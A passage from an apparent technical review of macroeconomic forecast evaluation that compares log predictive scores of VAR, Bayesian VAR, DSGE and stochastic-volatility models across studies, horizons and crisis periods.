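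He compared eleven models. Three are VARs estimated by ordinary least squares (OLS). Five are Bayesian VARs with a Minnesota prior, and Berg let the data determine how strongly it shrinks the coefficients. All eight have two lags and constant error variances. The remaining three are DSGE models from articles published in 2007:

- The small model, by An and Schorfheide, covers GDP, the GDP deflator and a short-term interest rate.
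- The medium model, by Smets and Wouters, adds consumption, investment, employment and real wages.
- The open-economy model, by Adolfson, Laséen, Lindé and Villani, adds eight more series, including exports, imports, the exchange rate, world GDP and the federal funds rate.

For each model and forecast origin, Berg simulated 5,000 outcomes, computed the mean and covariance matrix of the series he wanted to score, and evaluated a normal density with that mean and covariance matrix. This is the normal approximation that Krüger and colleagues found inconsistent under the log score. It should be more accurate here than in a model with stochastic volatility, because constant variances keep the predictive distribution close to normal. Berg reports that Warne and colleagues found only small differences between the approximation and their Kalman filter.

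The table gives average scores, which are Berg's sums divided by 49. "3 scored" means GDP, its deflator and the interest rate. The columns for 7 and 15 use the series in the medium and open-economy DSGE models, respectively.

| Model | Series in model | 3 scored, h = 1 | 3 scored, h = 4 | 7 scored, h = 1 | 7 scored, h = 4 | 15 scored, h = 1 | 15 scored, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS VAR | 3 | −4.41 | −4.67 | | | | |
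| OLS VAR | 7 | −4.51 | −4.67 | −10.69 | −10.10 | | |
| OLS VAR | 15 | −5.20 | −4.69 | −12.43 | −9.89 | −32.56 | −24.12 |
| Bayesian VAR | 3 | −4.28 | −4.69 | | | | |
| Bayesian VAR | 7 | −4.26 | −4.77 | −9.90 | −10.33 | | |
| Bayesian VAR | 15 | −4.23 | −4.81 | −9.88 | −10.24 | −24.37 | −25.56 |
| Bayesian VAR | 23 | −4.13 | −4.47 | −9.90 | −9.92 | −25.44 | −25.52 |
| Bayesian VAR | 38 | −4.33 | −4.69 | −10.52 | −9.86 | −26.58 | −25.21 |
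| DSGE, small | 3 | −4.19 | −4.85 | | | | |
| DSGE, medium | 7 | −4.27 | −3.81 | −9.88 | −8.79 | | |
| DSGE, open economy | 15 | −3.78 | −4.03 | −8.35 | −8.68 | −23.05 | −24.19 |

Four horizons and three selections of series give twelve comparisons. The open-economy DSGE model has the best score in nine of them, the medium DSGE model in two, an OLS VAR in one, and the Bayesian VARs in none.

### Good scores from mediocre point forecasts

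Four quarters ahead, the open-economy model ranks second of the eleven models on the log score but ninth on the accuracy of its point forecasts. Berg measures this accuracy by dividing each scored series' mean squared error by the series' variance over the evaluation window, then adding up the results. For three series, always predicting each series' average for the window would give a total of about 3. The Bayesian VAR with 23 series gets 3.09, and the open-economy model gets 4.77.

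Berg's other measure of point accuracy, the log determinant of the mean squared error matrix $\Omega$, makes it possible to estimate how much of the score comes from the covariance matrix. If a model's forecasts are normal and their covariance matrix stays the same every quarter, the highest average score it can reach with its given errors is

$$-\frac{n}{2}\left(\log 2\pi+1\right)-\frac{1}{2}\log\det\Omega$$

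which it reaches when the forecast covariance matrix equals $\Omega$. Two models' ceilings therefore differ by half the difference in their log determinants. Four quarters ahead, with three series, the log determinant is 0.31 for the open-economy model and −0.57 for the Bayesian VAR with 23 series. The VAR's ceiling is thus 0.44 points higher. Its actual score is 0.44 points lower, so the DSGE model made up almost 0.9 points a quarter through a covariance matrix that suited its errors better. (The models' covariance matrices do change a little as the sample grows, so this is approximate.)

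Berg suspects, perhaps rightly, that economic theory helps these models produce a plausible covariance structure. But a covariance matrix contains the width of each forecast as well as the correlations, and he does not report scores for single series, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the dependence term.

Berg's test of event probabilities is less favourable to the DSGE models. One event was GDP growth above 1.5% together with inflation below 2%, both at annual rates, which occurred in 44.9% of quarters. One quarter ahead, the open-economy model gave it an average probability of about 26% and had a Brier loss of 0.267. Forecasting 44.9% every quarter would have produced a lower loss, 0.247, and the Bayesian VAR with 23 series had a loss of 0.216, despite its lower joint score. The open-economy model also gave too much probability to the opposite combination, low growth with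 high inflation. Berg thinks the cause may be that the DSGE models make all real variables share one long-run trend, which the data may not support.

### What could explain the disagreement

The recession may be the reason, since Warne and colleagues' VAR forecast poorly during it. Berg also gives scores for a shorter window that ends in 2007 and has 33 forecasts per horizon. Subtracting these from the full scores gives the results for the last 16 forecasts. The next table shows each DSGE model's total lead, in points, over the Bayesian VAR with the same series.

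| DSGE model | Series scored | Horizon | First 33 forecasts | Last 16 forecasts | All 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open economy | 3 | 1 | 9.2 | 12.5 | 21.7 |
| Open economy | 3 | 4 | 11.0 | 27.5 | 38.5 |
| Open economy | 7 | 1 | 44.3 | 30.5 | 74.8 |
| Open economy | 7 | 4 | 27.5 | 48.9 | 76.4 |
| Open economy | 15 | 1 | 75.4 | −10.8 | 64.6 |
| Open economy | 15 | 4 | 44.3 | 22.7 | 67.0 |
| Medium | 3 | 1 | −14.5 | 14.4 | −0.1 |
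| Medium | 3 | 4 | 2.6 | 44.4 | 47.0 |
| Medium | 7 | 1 | −14.4 | 15.7 | 1.3 |
| Medium | 7 | 4 | 13.3 | 62.1 | 75.4 |

Both studies find that, four quarters ahead, the Bayesian VARs' scores fell a lot relative to those of DSGE models once the recession began. For the medium model with three series, nearly the whole lead comes from the 16 forecasts from that period. Berg's claim that leaving out the recession does not affect the ranking is too strong, because one quarter ahead the medium model goes from level with its VAR to well behind it.

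The two studies disagree about the years before the recession. Warne and colleagues' VAR generally scored higher, while in Berg's shorter window the open-economy DSGE model has the best score in all twelve comparisons. The recession therefore cannot explain this difference, which must come from the models, the data or the choice of series.

Christoffel, Warne and Coenen, in *Forecasting with DSGE models*, found that the New Area-Wide Model could not explain why wage growth slowed over their evaluation period, and so tended to overestimate nominal wages. They give this as the reason a large Bayesian VAR could beat it on the joint log score. If wages are the main reason, the VAR's advantage should shrink or disappear on a subset without them. Berg's open-economy model, a different DSGE model, did well on a selection of seven series that includes real wages.

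Hindsight may also have helped Berg's DSGE model. To keep the repeated estimation manageable, he fixed 31 of its parameters, such as how often firms change their prices, and took most of the priors for the others from the 2007 article. A forecaster at the end of 1998 had neither the model nor these values. But the same is true of any DSGE model built after 1999, so this casts doubt on the size of the lead Berg found more than it explains why the other study found none.

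The Bayesian VARs are probably the more promising place to look, because Berg's have a weakness at longer horizons. Four quarters ahead, with 15 series, the OLS VAR's scaled squared errors add up to 28.90 and the Bayesian VAR's to 21.64, yet the OLS VAR's log score is higher by 1.44 points a quarter. The Bayesian VAR's covariance matrix must have fitted its errors poorly. The prior may be one cause, because Berg shrinks all the coefficients towards zero. This is common for growth rates, but he keeps interest rates in levels, and a rate of 4% this quarter will very likely be followed by one near 4% next quarter. A prior centred on a random walk for those series might have closed some of the gap.

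None of this settles the question, because the studies differ in the DSGE model, the VAR and the data all at once. Scoring both DSGE models and both VARs on GDP, prices and the interest rate, with the same data and forecast origins, would settle much of it. The studies also differ in their scoring method, but that probably matters little.

### Whether more series help

Marginalised scores also allow a direct test of model size, because models with 3 and 38 series are scored on the same outcomes. Ding and Karlsson tried this kind of test on artificial data, where they knew the true model. They generated 100 observations from a VAR with two series, added six irrelevant ones, and estimated all 64 models that contain the series of interest and up to three of the other seven. The marginalised likelihood, computed one step ahead over the whole sample, was highest for the true model. They used only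 one simulated dataset, but the result shows that the measure can help exclude irrelevant series.

When estimated by OLS, Berg's larger VARs forecast the three core series worse one quarter ahead than the smaller ones do. Each equation has 7 coefficients in the smallest model and 31 in the largest, and the first estimation sample has 60 quarters. The Bayesian VARs' forecasts improve as series are added, up to 23, and then get worse. Berg attributes the decline to uncertainty about the covariance matrix, which has 741 distinct elements when there are 38 series. These results are averages, and the pattern changed over time.

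| Series in Bayesian VAR | h = 1, first 33 | h = 1, last 16 | h = 4, first 33 | h = 4, last 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.72 | −5.43 | −3.66 | −6.82 |
| 7 | −3.73 | −5.37 | −3.68 | −7.04 |
| 15 | −3.78 | −5.16 | −3.71 | −7.08 |
| 23 | −3.80 | −4.80 | −3.78 | −5.90 |
| 38 | −3.95 | −5.12 | −3.69 | −6.74 |

(Average log scores for GDP, the GDP deflator and the interest rate.)

Before the recession, the smallest Bayesian VAR, with three series, was the best at both horizons, although mostly by small margins. The 23-series model's overall lead comes entirely from the last 16 forecasts. It adds, among other things, consumer confidence, a leading indicator, share prices and a long-term interest rate, which one would expect to give some warning of a downturn. An economist choosing the model's size on the evidence available in 2007 would have picked three series and missed the larger model's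 later gains.

Results for American data are similarly mixed. In *Bayesian estimation of large dimensional time varying VARs using copulas*, Tsionas, Izzeldin and Trapani (2019) used quarterly series from 1959 to 2013 in systems of three, seven and twelve variables. The smallest system has GDP, consumer prices and the federal funds rate. The next adds wages, money, the oil price and share prices, and the largest adds consumption, investment, housing starts, payroll employment and a survey of purchasing managers. They compared VARs with VARMA models, in which each series also depends on past errors. They estimated both with their own method, which fits the equations separately and joins them with a copula, and compared the results with those from an earlier method by Chan, Eisenstat and Koop.

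| Model | Estimation method | 3 series | 7 series | 12 series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAR, four lags | Tsionas and colleagues | −183.1 | −184.2 | −189.0 |
| VARMA | Tsionas and colleagues | −180.5 | −180.2 | −180.0 |
| VAR, four lags | Chan, Eisenstat and Koop | −187.1 | −187.2 | −191.0 |
| VARMA, first prior | Chan, Eisenstat and Koop | −182.5 | −182.2 | −181.1 |
| VARMA, second prior | Chan, Eisenstat and Koop | −188.1 | −185.4 | −187.4 |

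These are sums of log predictive likelihoods for the three series that all the systems share. Tsionas and colleagues do not state the horizon or the number of quarters, so the sums cannot be converted to averages. Without marginalisation, the VAR's total falls from −187.1 with three series to −496.9 with twelve, but this drop does not show whether the larger model is worse.

The first two rows should be read with some caution. A three-series model scored on three series has no other series to marginalise out, so its score should equal the full joint score that Tsionas and colleagues report separately. The two scores match for the older method, but for their own method the full joint scores are −187.1 for the VAR and −182.5 for the VARMA, which are 4.0 and 2.0 points lower than the values in the table. These gaps are similar in size to the effects of model size that the table is meant to measure.

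Whether adding series improves the forecasts seems to depend on the model. Tsionas and colleagues conclude that forecasts improve slightly as the system grows, and that this supports large VARs. Their VARMA scores do improve, by half a point in total, but both VARs forecast worst with twelve series. With the older method, whose figures are consistent, the VAR loses 3.9 points between three series and twelve, while the VARMA with the first prior gains 1.4.

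## Thirty US series, 1975 to 2019: the ranking changes with the horizon

In Chan and Qi's comparison, common volatility scored higher than Cholesky volatility both one and four quarters ahead. Joshua Chan had earlier compared the same two specifications in *Comparing Stochastic Volatility Specifications for Large Bayesian VARs* (2022) and found that which one scored higher depended on the horizon.

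Chan used 30 quarterly US series from FRED-QD, ending in 2019, before the pandemic. The smallest of his three panels has seven series: GDP, industrial production, unemployment, consumer prices, real hourly earnings, the federal funds rate and the ten-year Treasury yield. The others have 15 and 30. Each model has four lags. The benchmark has constant variances, and the other three models have common, Cholesky and factor volatility, respectively. The factor model resembles Kastner and Huber's and has four common shocks in every panel, with variances that change over time. The table gives his sums of log predictive likelihoods for an evaluation window from the first quarter of 1975 to the last quarter of 2019.

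| Series | Horizon | Constant | Common | Cholesky | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | −1,858 | −1,719 | −1,625 | −1,613 |
| 15 | 1 | −5,070 | −4,764 | −4,612 | −4,604 |
| 30 | 1 | −11,271 | −8,579 | −8,035 | −8,424 |
| 7 | 4 | −2,573 | −2,321 | −2,311 | −2,312 |
| 15 | 4 | −6,243 | −5,631 | −5,821 | −5,772 |
| 30 | 4 | −15,715 | −10,030 | −11,739 | −11,348 |

The window has 180 quarters. If the first forecast origin is the last quarter of 1974, there are 180 forecasts one quarter ahead and 177 four quarters ahead. Dividing each flexible model's total lead over common volatility by the number of forecasts gives its average lead, in points per quarter.

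| Series | Cholesky, h = 1 | Cholesky, h = 4 | Factor, h = 1 | Factor, h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +0.52 | +0.06 | +0.59 | +0.05 |
| 15 | +0.84 | −1.07 | +0.89 | −0.80 |
| 30 | +3.02 | −9.66 | +0.86 | −7.45 |

(The paper does not give the number of four-quarter forecasts. With 180 of them, −9.66 would become −9.49.)

With 30 series, the Cholesky model's density at the next quarter's outcome was about 20 times the common model's, as a geometric mean. At the outcome four quarters ahead, it was about 1/16,000 of the common model's. The ranking also reversed with 15 series, but by much less. With seven series, the Cholesky model was still ahead at four quarters, but its lead nearly disappeared.

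Chan writes that the forecasts lead to mostly the same conclusions as his comparison of marginal likelihoods, in which both flexible models beat common volatility in every panel. This is true one quarter ahead. He notes that common volatility tends to do better in the larger panels at longer horizons, but he does not test why.

### Three forecasts called "four quarters ahead"

An economist who forecasts "four quarters ahead" may be forecasting any of three things:

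- **The fourth quarter alone.** The forecast density is $p(y_{t+4}\mid y_{1:t})$. For GDP, it describes growth between the third and fourth quarters after the origin.
- **Growth over the four quarters.** The forecast is for the sum $y_{t+1}+y_{t+2}+y_{t+3}+y_{t+4}$, or the average if the data are annual rates.
- **The whole path.** The forecast density is $p(y_{t+1},y_{t+2},y_{t+3},y_{t+4}\mid y_{1:t})$, which covers every series in all four quarters, 120 values in a panel of 30.

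Chan does not spell out his definition, but "4-step-ahead" normally means the fourth quarter alone.

All three densities can come from the same simulation. *Large Bayesian VARs for Binary, Censored and Count Variables* (2025) stacks the VAR's equations for all the quarters up to the horizon. Given the parameters and volatilities, the whole path is jointly normal, so the economist can use the density of the full path, of the last quarter alone, or of the sum of the quarters.

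The choice can greatly change the gap between two models' scores. Suppose a growth rate follows an autoregression with coefficient 0.5 and shocks of variance one. One forecaster knows this, while the other has the right long-run mean and variance but treats the quarters as independent. The table shows the first forecaster's expected lead.

| What they forecast | Expected lead |
|---|---|
| Fourth quarter alone | 0.002 |
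| Growth over four quarters | 0.23 |
| Whole path | 0.58 |

Today's growth rate is almost no help in predicting growth four quarters ahead, so the two forecasts for that quarter are nearly identical. But the second forecaster ignores the tendency of strong quarters to follow strong quarters, so her forecast of total growth over the four quarters is far too certain.

McAlinn, Aastveit and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Macroeconomic Forecasting*, forecast six monthly US series 1, 12 and 24 months ahead. For most of the longer forecasts, they chose cumulative changes. For investment, which they measure by new manufacturing orders, they added up a full year of monthly changes, since a policymaker has little use for a forecast of the change between the eleventh and twelfth months. They expected the ranking of models to vary by horizon, so they calibrated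 their combination of models separately for each.

Chan's four-quarter scores are therefore an imperfect guide for a central bank that wants to know how much prices will rise over the next year. A model could forecast inflation in the fourth quarter well and still forecast the year's total poorly if it gets the dependence between quarters wrong.

### Why one-quarter scores add up

The density a model assigns to a whole dataset, after averaging over its prior, is the marginal likelihood. The chain rule shows that its logarithm is a sum of one-quarter-ahead scores. With two quarters of data and parameters $\theta$, the marginal likelihood is

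$$p(y_1,y_2)=\int p(y_2\mid y_1,\theta)\,p(y_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

By Bayes' rule, $p(y_1\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)=p(y_1)\,p(\theta\mid y_1)$. Substituting this gives

$$p(y_1,y_2)=p(y_1)\int p(y_2\mid y_1,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid y_1)\,d\theta=p(y_1)\,p(y_2\mid y_1)$$

The integral is the forecast that a Bayesian makes after seeing the first quarter and updating the parameters. Repeating the step for every quarter, taking logarithms and splitting the sum at a quarter $t_0$ gives

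$$\log p(y_{1:T})=\log p(y_{1:t_0})+\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_{1:t-1})$$

The last term is the sum of one-quarter scores over the evaluation window, and the data up to $t_0$ are the training sample. The difference between two models' sums is therefore a log Bayes factor, conditional on the training sample. Chopin and colleagues label their accumulated scores this way. Over the 255 months from January 2000 to March 2021, their models with stochastic volatility finished about 2.17 points ahead of one with nearly constant variances, a lead that multiplies the odds in their favor by about nine.

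Geweke's reason for leaving the training sample out of the comparison is that the marginal likelihood depends on the prior, and economists seldom agree on one. Suppose a series has an unknown mean and a known variance of one, and the prior for the mean is normal and centred on zero. Widening the prior's standard deviation from 10 to 1,000 lowers the score of a first observation near zero by 4.6 points. It changes the score of a similar second observation by less than 0.01, because the first observation has already largely determined the estimate of the mean. A VAR with 30 series and four lags has 3,600 coefficients besides the intercepts, so the prior can affect its early scores much more. Geweke proposes using the posterior from the training sample as the prior for the remaining observations. He expected the original prior to matter little once the training sample was long enough, though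 he left the question open.

With 30 series, the Cholesky model's 544-point lead over the common one in Chan's results corresponds to a Bayes factor of about $10^{236}$. This factor only compares the two models, so the Cholesky model could still be wrong. *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* (2019) points out that the log marginal likelihood can be read as a running forecast score even when every model considered is wrong.

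### Why four-quarter scores do not

Scores for the fourth quarter alone do not add up to a log marginal likelihood. The chain rule requires the density of each quarter given all earlier quarters, but $p(y_{t+4}\mid y_{1:t})$ does not condition on the three quarters before $t+4$. For example, a single shock that permanently raises the level of a series can lower four successive scores, which also makes the scores correlated over time. The common model's lead of 1,709 points is therefore not a log Bayes factor. McAlinn and colleagues describe their sums of log density ratios at longer horizons as extending Bayes factors, but the extension applies only to the formula and not to its interpretation as evidence.

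Log scores for whole four-quarter paths, by contrast, add up to the same total as the one-quarter scores if an economist scores a path at every fourth origin, so that the paths fit end to end. This is because the density of a path is the product of four one-quarter densities, each conditional on what happened in the quarters before.

In Chan's large panel, the Cholesky model leads the common one by about 12 points on average over the whole four-quarter path, four times its one-quarter lead, but trails it by almost 10 on the last quarter alone. Either model could fairly be described as better "four quarters ahead", depending on whether the phrase means the whole path or only its last quarter.

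The results are consistent because the path score evaluates the forecast of each quarter given the actual data for the quarters before it. A forecast of the fourth quarter alone averages over the model's own simulations of the first three quarters, so a model can forecast well one quarter ahead and still forecast poorly four quarters ahead.

The reversal is also evidence against both models. The log score is strictly proper, so if either model, with its prior, had generated the data, it would have the highest expected score at every horizon. When Chan generated 100 artificial datasets from each of his three volatility models, with ten series and 400 observations, the true model had the highest marginal likelihood of the candidates in all 300. With the actual data, the common model loses by 544 points at one horizon and the Cholesky model by 1,709 at the other, so neither is a plausible description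 of how the economy produced these series.

### Checking the scores against the marginal likelihoods

Chan computed the marginal likelihoods by a separate method, so they provide a check on his one-quarter scores. A model's log marginal likelihood minus the sum of its one-quarter scores should equal its score for the quarters before 1975. This difference should be broadly similar across models with similar priors.

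| Series | Model | Log marginal likelihood | One-quarter sum, 1975–2019 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Constant | −2,583 | −1,858 | −725 |
| 7 | Common | −2,410 | −1,719 | −691 |
| 7 | Cholesky | −2,315 | −1,625 | −690 |
| 15 | Constant | −6,919 | −5,070 | −1,849 |
| 15 | Common | −6,618 | −4,764 | −1,854 |
| 15 | Cholesky | −6,443 | −4,612 | −1,831 |
| 15 | Factor | −6,454 | −4,604 | −1,850 |
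| 30 | Constant | −12,783 | −11,271 | −1,512 |
| 30 | Common | −12,024 | −8,579 | −3,445 |
| 30 | Cholesky | −11,382 | −8,035 | −3,347 |

(The factor model appears only with 15 series, where both calculations used four factors.)

Nine of the ten rows look reasonable. An exact match can't be expected, because Chan scales the prior by the variances of the series, and those change if he recomputed them at each forecast origin. The remainder for the other row, the constant-variance VAR with 30 series, is about 1,900 points too high. It would mean that this model scored better before 1975 on 30 series than on 15, while the larger panel lowers the score by about 1,500 points for the other two models.

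The one-quarter sum is more likely to be wrong than the marginal likelihood, which has an exact formula for this model. If this model's remainder were like those of the other models, the sum would be near −9,400 instead of −11,271, and the common model's lead over constant variances would shrink from 15.0 points a quarter to about 4.5.

The cause could be a misprint, a difference in settings, or simulation error. The model's exact forecast density has fatter tails than a normal density, and a limited number of posterior draws may miss those tails when an outcome is extreme. Only the large panel includes total bank reserves, which rose many times over in late 2008. Whatever the cause, the model's four-quarter score of −15,715 is also doubtful.

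The comparison between common and Cholesky volatility passes the check. The Cholesky model leads by 95, 175 and 642 points on the marginal likelihood in the three panels, and by 94, 152 and 544 on the one-quarter scores, so most of its advantage comes from the evaluation window. The four-quarter scores, on which the ranking reverses, have no similar check.

The number of factors that gives the highest marginal likelihood also grows with the panel, from one to four to ten. With 30 series, the four-factor model that Chan used for the forecasts is therefore probably not the best of its kind. Using ten factors would likely raise its one-quarter-ahead score, but it is unclear whether the four-quarter-ahead score would also rise.

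### How much the prior explains

Chan's models differ in their priors as well as their volatility specifications. The constant and common versions use the natural conjugate prior, in which a single number, $\kappa$, controls how loosely all the coefficients are shrunk. The Cholesky and factor versions use a prior with two such numbers, $\kappa_1$ for a series' own lags and $\kappa_2$ for the lags of other series. To see how much this matters, Chan re-estimated these two versions with $\kappa_1=\kappa_2$, which he calls the symmetric prior. He also tried fixing the two numbers at values from earlier research, $\kappa_1=0.04$ and $\kappa_2=0.0016$, instead of estimating them. The table gives log marginal likelihoods for 15 series.

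| Prior | Common | Cholesky | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | −6,702 | −6,474 | −6,491 |
| Symmetric, estimated | −6,618 | −6,620 | −6,658 |
| Asymmetric, estimated | not available | −6,443 | −6,454 |

With the symmetric prior, the Cholesky model's lead of 175 points turns into a deficit of 2, and the factor model falls 40 points behind. Over the full sample, the whole advantage of the flexible models in this panel therefore comes from the prior. Separate shrinkage for other series' lags improved the score more than giving each of the 15 series its own log variance. Chan concludes that choosing a suitable prior is at least as important as choosing a volatility specification.

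He ran this experiment for only 15 series and used the marginal likelihood, which measures one-quarter-ahead forecast performance. The experiment does not show whether the prior also explains the flexible models' poor scores four quarters ahead.

The estimated values for the large panel make this an important gap.

| Series | Common: κ | Cholesky: κ₁, own lags | Cholesky: κ₂, other lags |
|---|---|---|---|
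| 7 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.0032 |
| 15 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.0022 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00002 |

These are prior variances for coefficients on the first lag, with the series in comparable units. When the number of series rises from 15 to 30, $\kappa_2$ falls by a factor of about 100. A value of 0.00002 means a standard deviation of 0.0045, so last quarter's values of the other 29 series have almost no influence on the forecast. The Cholesky model is then close to 30 separate autoregressions with correlated shocks. Under common volatility, the coefficients on other series' lags have a prior standard deviation of about 0.32. The factor model has nearly the same values as the Cholesky model and also falls far behind at the longer horizon.

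### What could cause the reversal

Since Chan tests no explanation for the reversal, everything that follows is conjecture, though his numbers fit some explanations better than others.

Compounding coefficient errors do not seem to explain why the Cholesky model's average score falls by 22 points between the two horizons while the common model's falls by only 9. The common model shrinks the coefficients on other series' lags much less, so it has more room for coefficient errors, and compounding should hurt it more. Errors can compound because a four-quarter forecast applies the same coefficients four times. If a series has a true autoregressive coefficient of 0.9 and the model uses 1.0, the resulting forecast error grows from 10% of the series' current distance from its mean after one quarter to 34% after four. In a less persistent series, with a true coefficient of 0.3 and an estimate of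 0.4, the error shrinks from 10% to less than 2%. Eight of the 30 series are in levels and could suffer from compounding, including four interest rates and unemployment.

A better candidate is the way uncertainty about volatility grows. In all three models, the log variances follow autoregressions. If such a process has persistence $\phi$ and shocks with variance $\sigma^2$, the forecast of the log variance four quarters ahead has variance

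$$\sigma^2\left(1+\phi^2+\phi^4+\phi^6\right)$$

which is almost $4\sigma^2$ when $\phi$ is close to one. The common model has one such path for all the series, and the Cholesky model has one per series. Suppose each of 30 uncorrelated series will have a standard deviation of either 0.5 or 1.5, with equal probability, and all of them turn out to have 1.5. A model in which they switch together loses log 2, or 0.7 points, compared with a forecaster who knew the standard deviation. A model in which each switches separately loses 0.14 points per series, or 4.3 in total, because it gives almost no probability to all 30 being turbulent at once.

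There is some evidence that volatilities move together. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (Chan, 2023) cites work by Carriero, Clark and Marcellino, who estimated separate volatilities for 14 US series and found that one component explained about 66% of their variation. The Cholesky model can reproduce common volatility in principle, but its volatility processes are independent, so it has no built-in tendency for them to move together. The four-quarter ranking is also consistent with volatilities moving together. With both 15 and 30 series, common volatility ranks first, followed by factor volatility, in which the changing variances of the common shocks affect many series at once, and then Cholesky. One quarter ahead, the effect should be much smaller because current volatility is a good guide to next quarter's.

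Forecast errors also accumulate across series, because a joint score sums terms from all of them. This alone would roughly double the Cholesky model's total four-quarter deficit between 15 and 30 series. The total instead grows about ninefold, and the deficit per series rises from 0.07 to 0.32 points, so something about the larger panel must also make the forecasts worse for the average series.

The sharp fall in $\kappa_2$ happens at the same point. Short-term interest rates show how it could matter. The federal funds rate, the three-month Treasury bill rate and the one-year yield normally stay close together. If the model treats each as a random walk that follows its own past, nothing in it keeps them close, and the standard deviation of the forecast gap between any two doubles from one quarter ahead to four. If the actual gap is no more variable than before, the forecast is twice as wide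 as it should be. As in the GDP example, this lowers the score by about 0.32 points a quarter for each such gap. The panel has only a handful of pairs this close, so they might explain one or two of the 9.7 points.

Simulation error may also contribute. It biases log scores downward, and the bias is probably larger for a forecast that simulates 30 volatilities over four quarters than for one that simulates a single volatility. Chan reports numerical standard errors of less than two points for the marginal likelihoods shown here, but none for the forecast scores.

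Chan and Qi's results give some reason to think the problem is the prior more than the volatility. Their tensor VARs restrict the coefficients in the same way under both specifications, and the common model's lead over the Cholesky model shrinks from 1.01 points to 0.45 as the horizon lengthens. If separate volatility paths were the main problem, the lead should grow. This is weak evidence, however, because their window and series are different.

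Two further runs of Chan's exercise would separate the main explanations. The first would score four-quarter-ahead forecasts from the Cholesky model with the symmetric prior. If they scored as well as the common model's, the asymmetric prior would be the cause of the gap. The second would keep the asymmetric prior but let the volatilities share a few common shocks, an extension that Chan's review attributes to Chan, Eisenstat and Strachan. If that closed the gap, the independent volatility paths would be the cause.

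## The 2008 crisis and the pandemic: when a few quarters decide the average

The log score falls towards minus infinity as the forecast density at the outcome approaches zero, so one quarter can outweigh decades of others. A normal forecast's score falls with the square of the distance between the outcome and the centre of the forecast. A Student t forecast has fatter tails, so far from the centre its score falls only with the logarithm of that distance.

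The table compares a standard normal forecast with a Student t forecast with five degrees of freedom, both centred on zero.

| Outcome | Normal | Student t | Normal's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.92 | −0.97 | 0.05 |
| 1 | −1.42 | −1.52 | 0.10 |
| 3 | −5.42 | −4.06 | −1.36 |
| 10 | −50.92 | −10.10 | −40.82 |
| 20 | −200.92 | −14.15 | −186.77 |

In a window of 57 quarters, a single outcome of 10 lowers the normal forecast's average log predictive likelihood by 0.72 relative to the other forecast's. The normal forecast's advantage in any one quarter is never more than 0.10, so even at that maximum it would need more than 400 quarters, or over a century, to make up the loss.

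If forty uncorrelated series all miss by four standard deviations in the same quarter, the quadratic term lowers a normal forecast's joint score by 320 points, which lowers a 57-quarter average by 5.6 points. Chan and Qi's forty-series window includes 2020, so its average could be affected in this way.

### Reading a cumulative score plot

A cumulative score plot shows which quarters produced a model's lead. To compare models $A$ and $B$, the economist adds up the differences in their log scores and plots the running total against the date:

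$$C_T=\sum_{t\le T}\left[\log p_A(y^o_t)-\log p_B(y^o_t)\right]$$

The line rises when $A$ scores higher and falls when $B$ does. The change in height between two dates is $A$'s total lead over that period, and dividing it by the number of quarters gives the average lead. The lead came from many quarters if the line slopes steadily and from only a few if it jumps.

Suppose the normal and Student t forecasters above face 56 outcomes from a standard normal distribution and then one outcome of 10. The normal forecaster's cumulative lead in log score grows by about 0.03 a quarter to about 1.9, then drops by 40.8. She trails by an average of 0.68 a quarter over the 57 quarters, although her forecast distribution was correct for the first 56.

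Chopin and colleagues plot each model's own cumulative score for six monthly US series. All the scores fall steeply in 2008 and 2020, when the gap between the models with stochastic volatility and the one with nearly constant variances also widens. The vertical axis uses a logarithmic scale adapted to include negative numbers, so equal distances do not represent equal differences in score.

The final gap of 2.17 points could be entirely simulation error. Chopin and colleagues ran their algorithm 20 times on one artificial dataset, and after 640 periods the cumulative score had a variance of about 8 across runs. If this variance builds up steadily, simulation error over the 255 months of real data has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points for each model and 2.5 for the difference between two. The pandemic months changed the ranking of the models with two, four and six lags, but these models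 finished within 0.10 points of each other, which is too small a difference to interpret.

### Twenty series in calm and crisis

Hiraki, Chib and Omori (2026), in *Dynamic Factor Stochastic Volatility-in-Mean VAR for Large Macroeconomic Panels*, report results separately for normal times, the financial crisis and the pandemic. They use 20 quarterly US series from FRED-QD, running from 1960 to the third quarter of 2024. They forecast up to four quarters ahead, with the first forecast origin in the last quarter of 1999.

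The benchmark is a VAR with a separate volatility process for each series. The eight models compared with it each have three common factors. In the dynamic versions, but not the static ones, the factors are persistent, so a common shock this quarter also affects the factors next quarter. Some versions also let volatility affect the level of each series, or include leverage, a correlation between a factor's shocks and changes in its volatility.

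The next table shows how much two of these models, both with leverage, reduced total squared error relative to the benchmark one quarter ahead. The crisis covers 2008 and 2009, the pandemic covers 2020 and 2021, and normal times are all other quarters since 2000.

| Series | Dynamic, normal | Static, normal | Dynamic, crisis | Static, crisis | Dynamic, pandemic | Static, pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
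| Real GDP | 6.6% | −7.5% | −15.6% | −122.2% | −11.6% | 5.8% |
| Industrial production | −22.6% | −61.1% | −6.0% | −88.4% | −25.4% | 7.3% |
| Consumption prices | −7.1% | 6.6% | 6.4% | 6.3% | 30.9% | 15.7% |
| Federal funds rate | −31.6% | −47.8% | 56.8% | 48.8% | 46.0% | 58.2% |
| S&P 500 | 12.2% | 15.1% | 14.3% | 12.3% | −47.6% | −23.8% |
| 3-month Treasury spread | 35.4% | 31.0% | 67.3% | 58.5% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
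| Series improved, of 20 | 15 | 8 | 15 | 9 | 9 | 13 |

The dynamic version did better in the financial crisis, when it reduced the error by at least 10% for ten series, compared with six in normal times. But in the pandemic, the static version improved on the benchmark for more series. This is probably because a model with a persistent factor predicts that a fall in activity will continue into the next quarter, whereas in 2020 the economy collapsed in one quarter and rebounded in the next.

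Four quarters ahead, the dynamic version's error for the federal funds rate was 45% smaller than the benchmark's in normal times and 85% larger in the financial crisis, the reverse of the one-quarter pattern.

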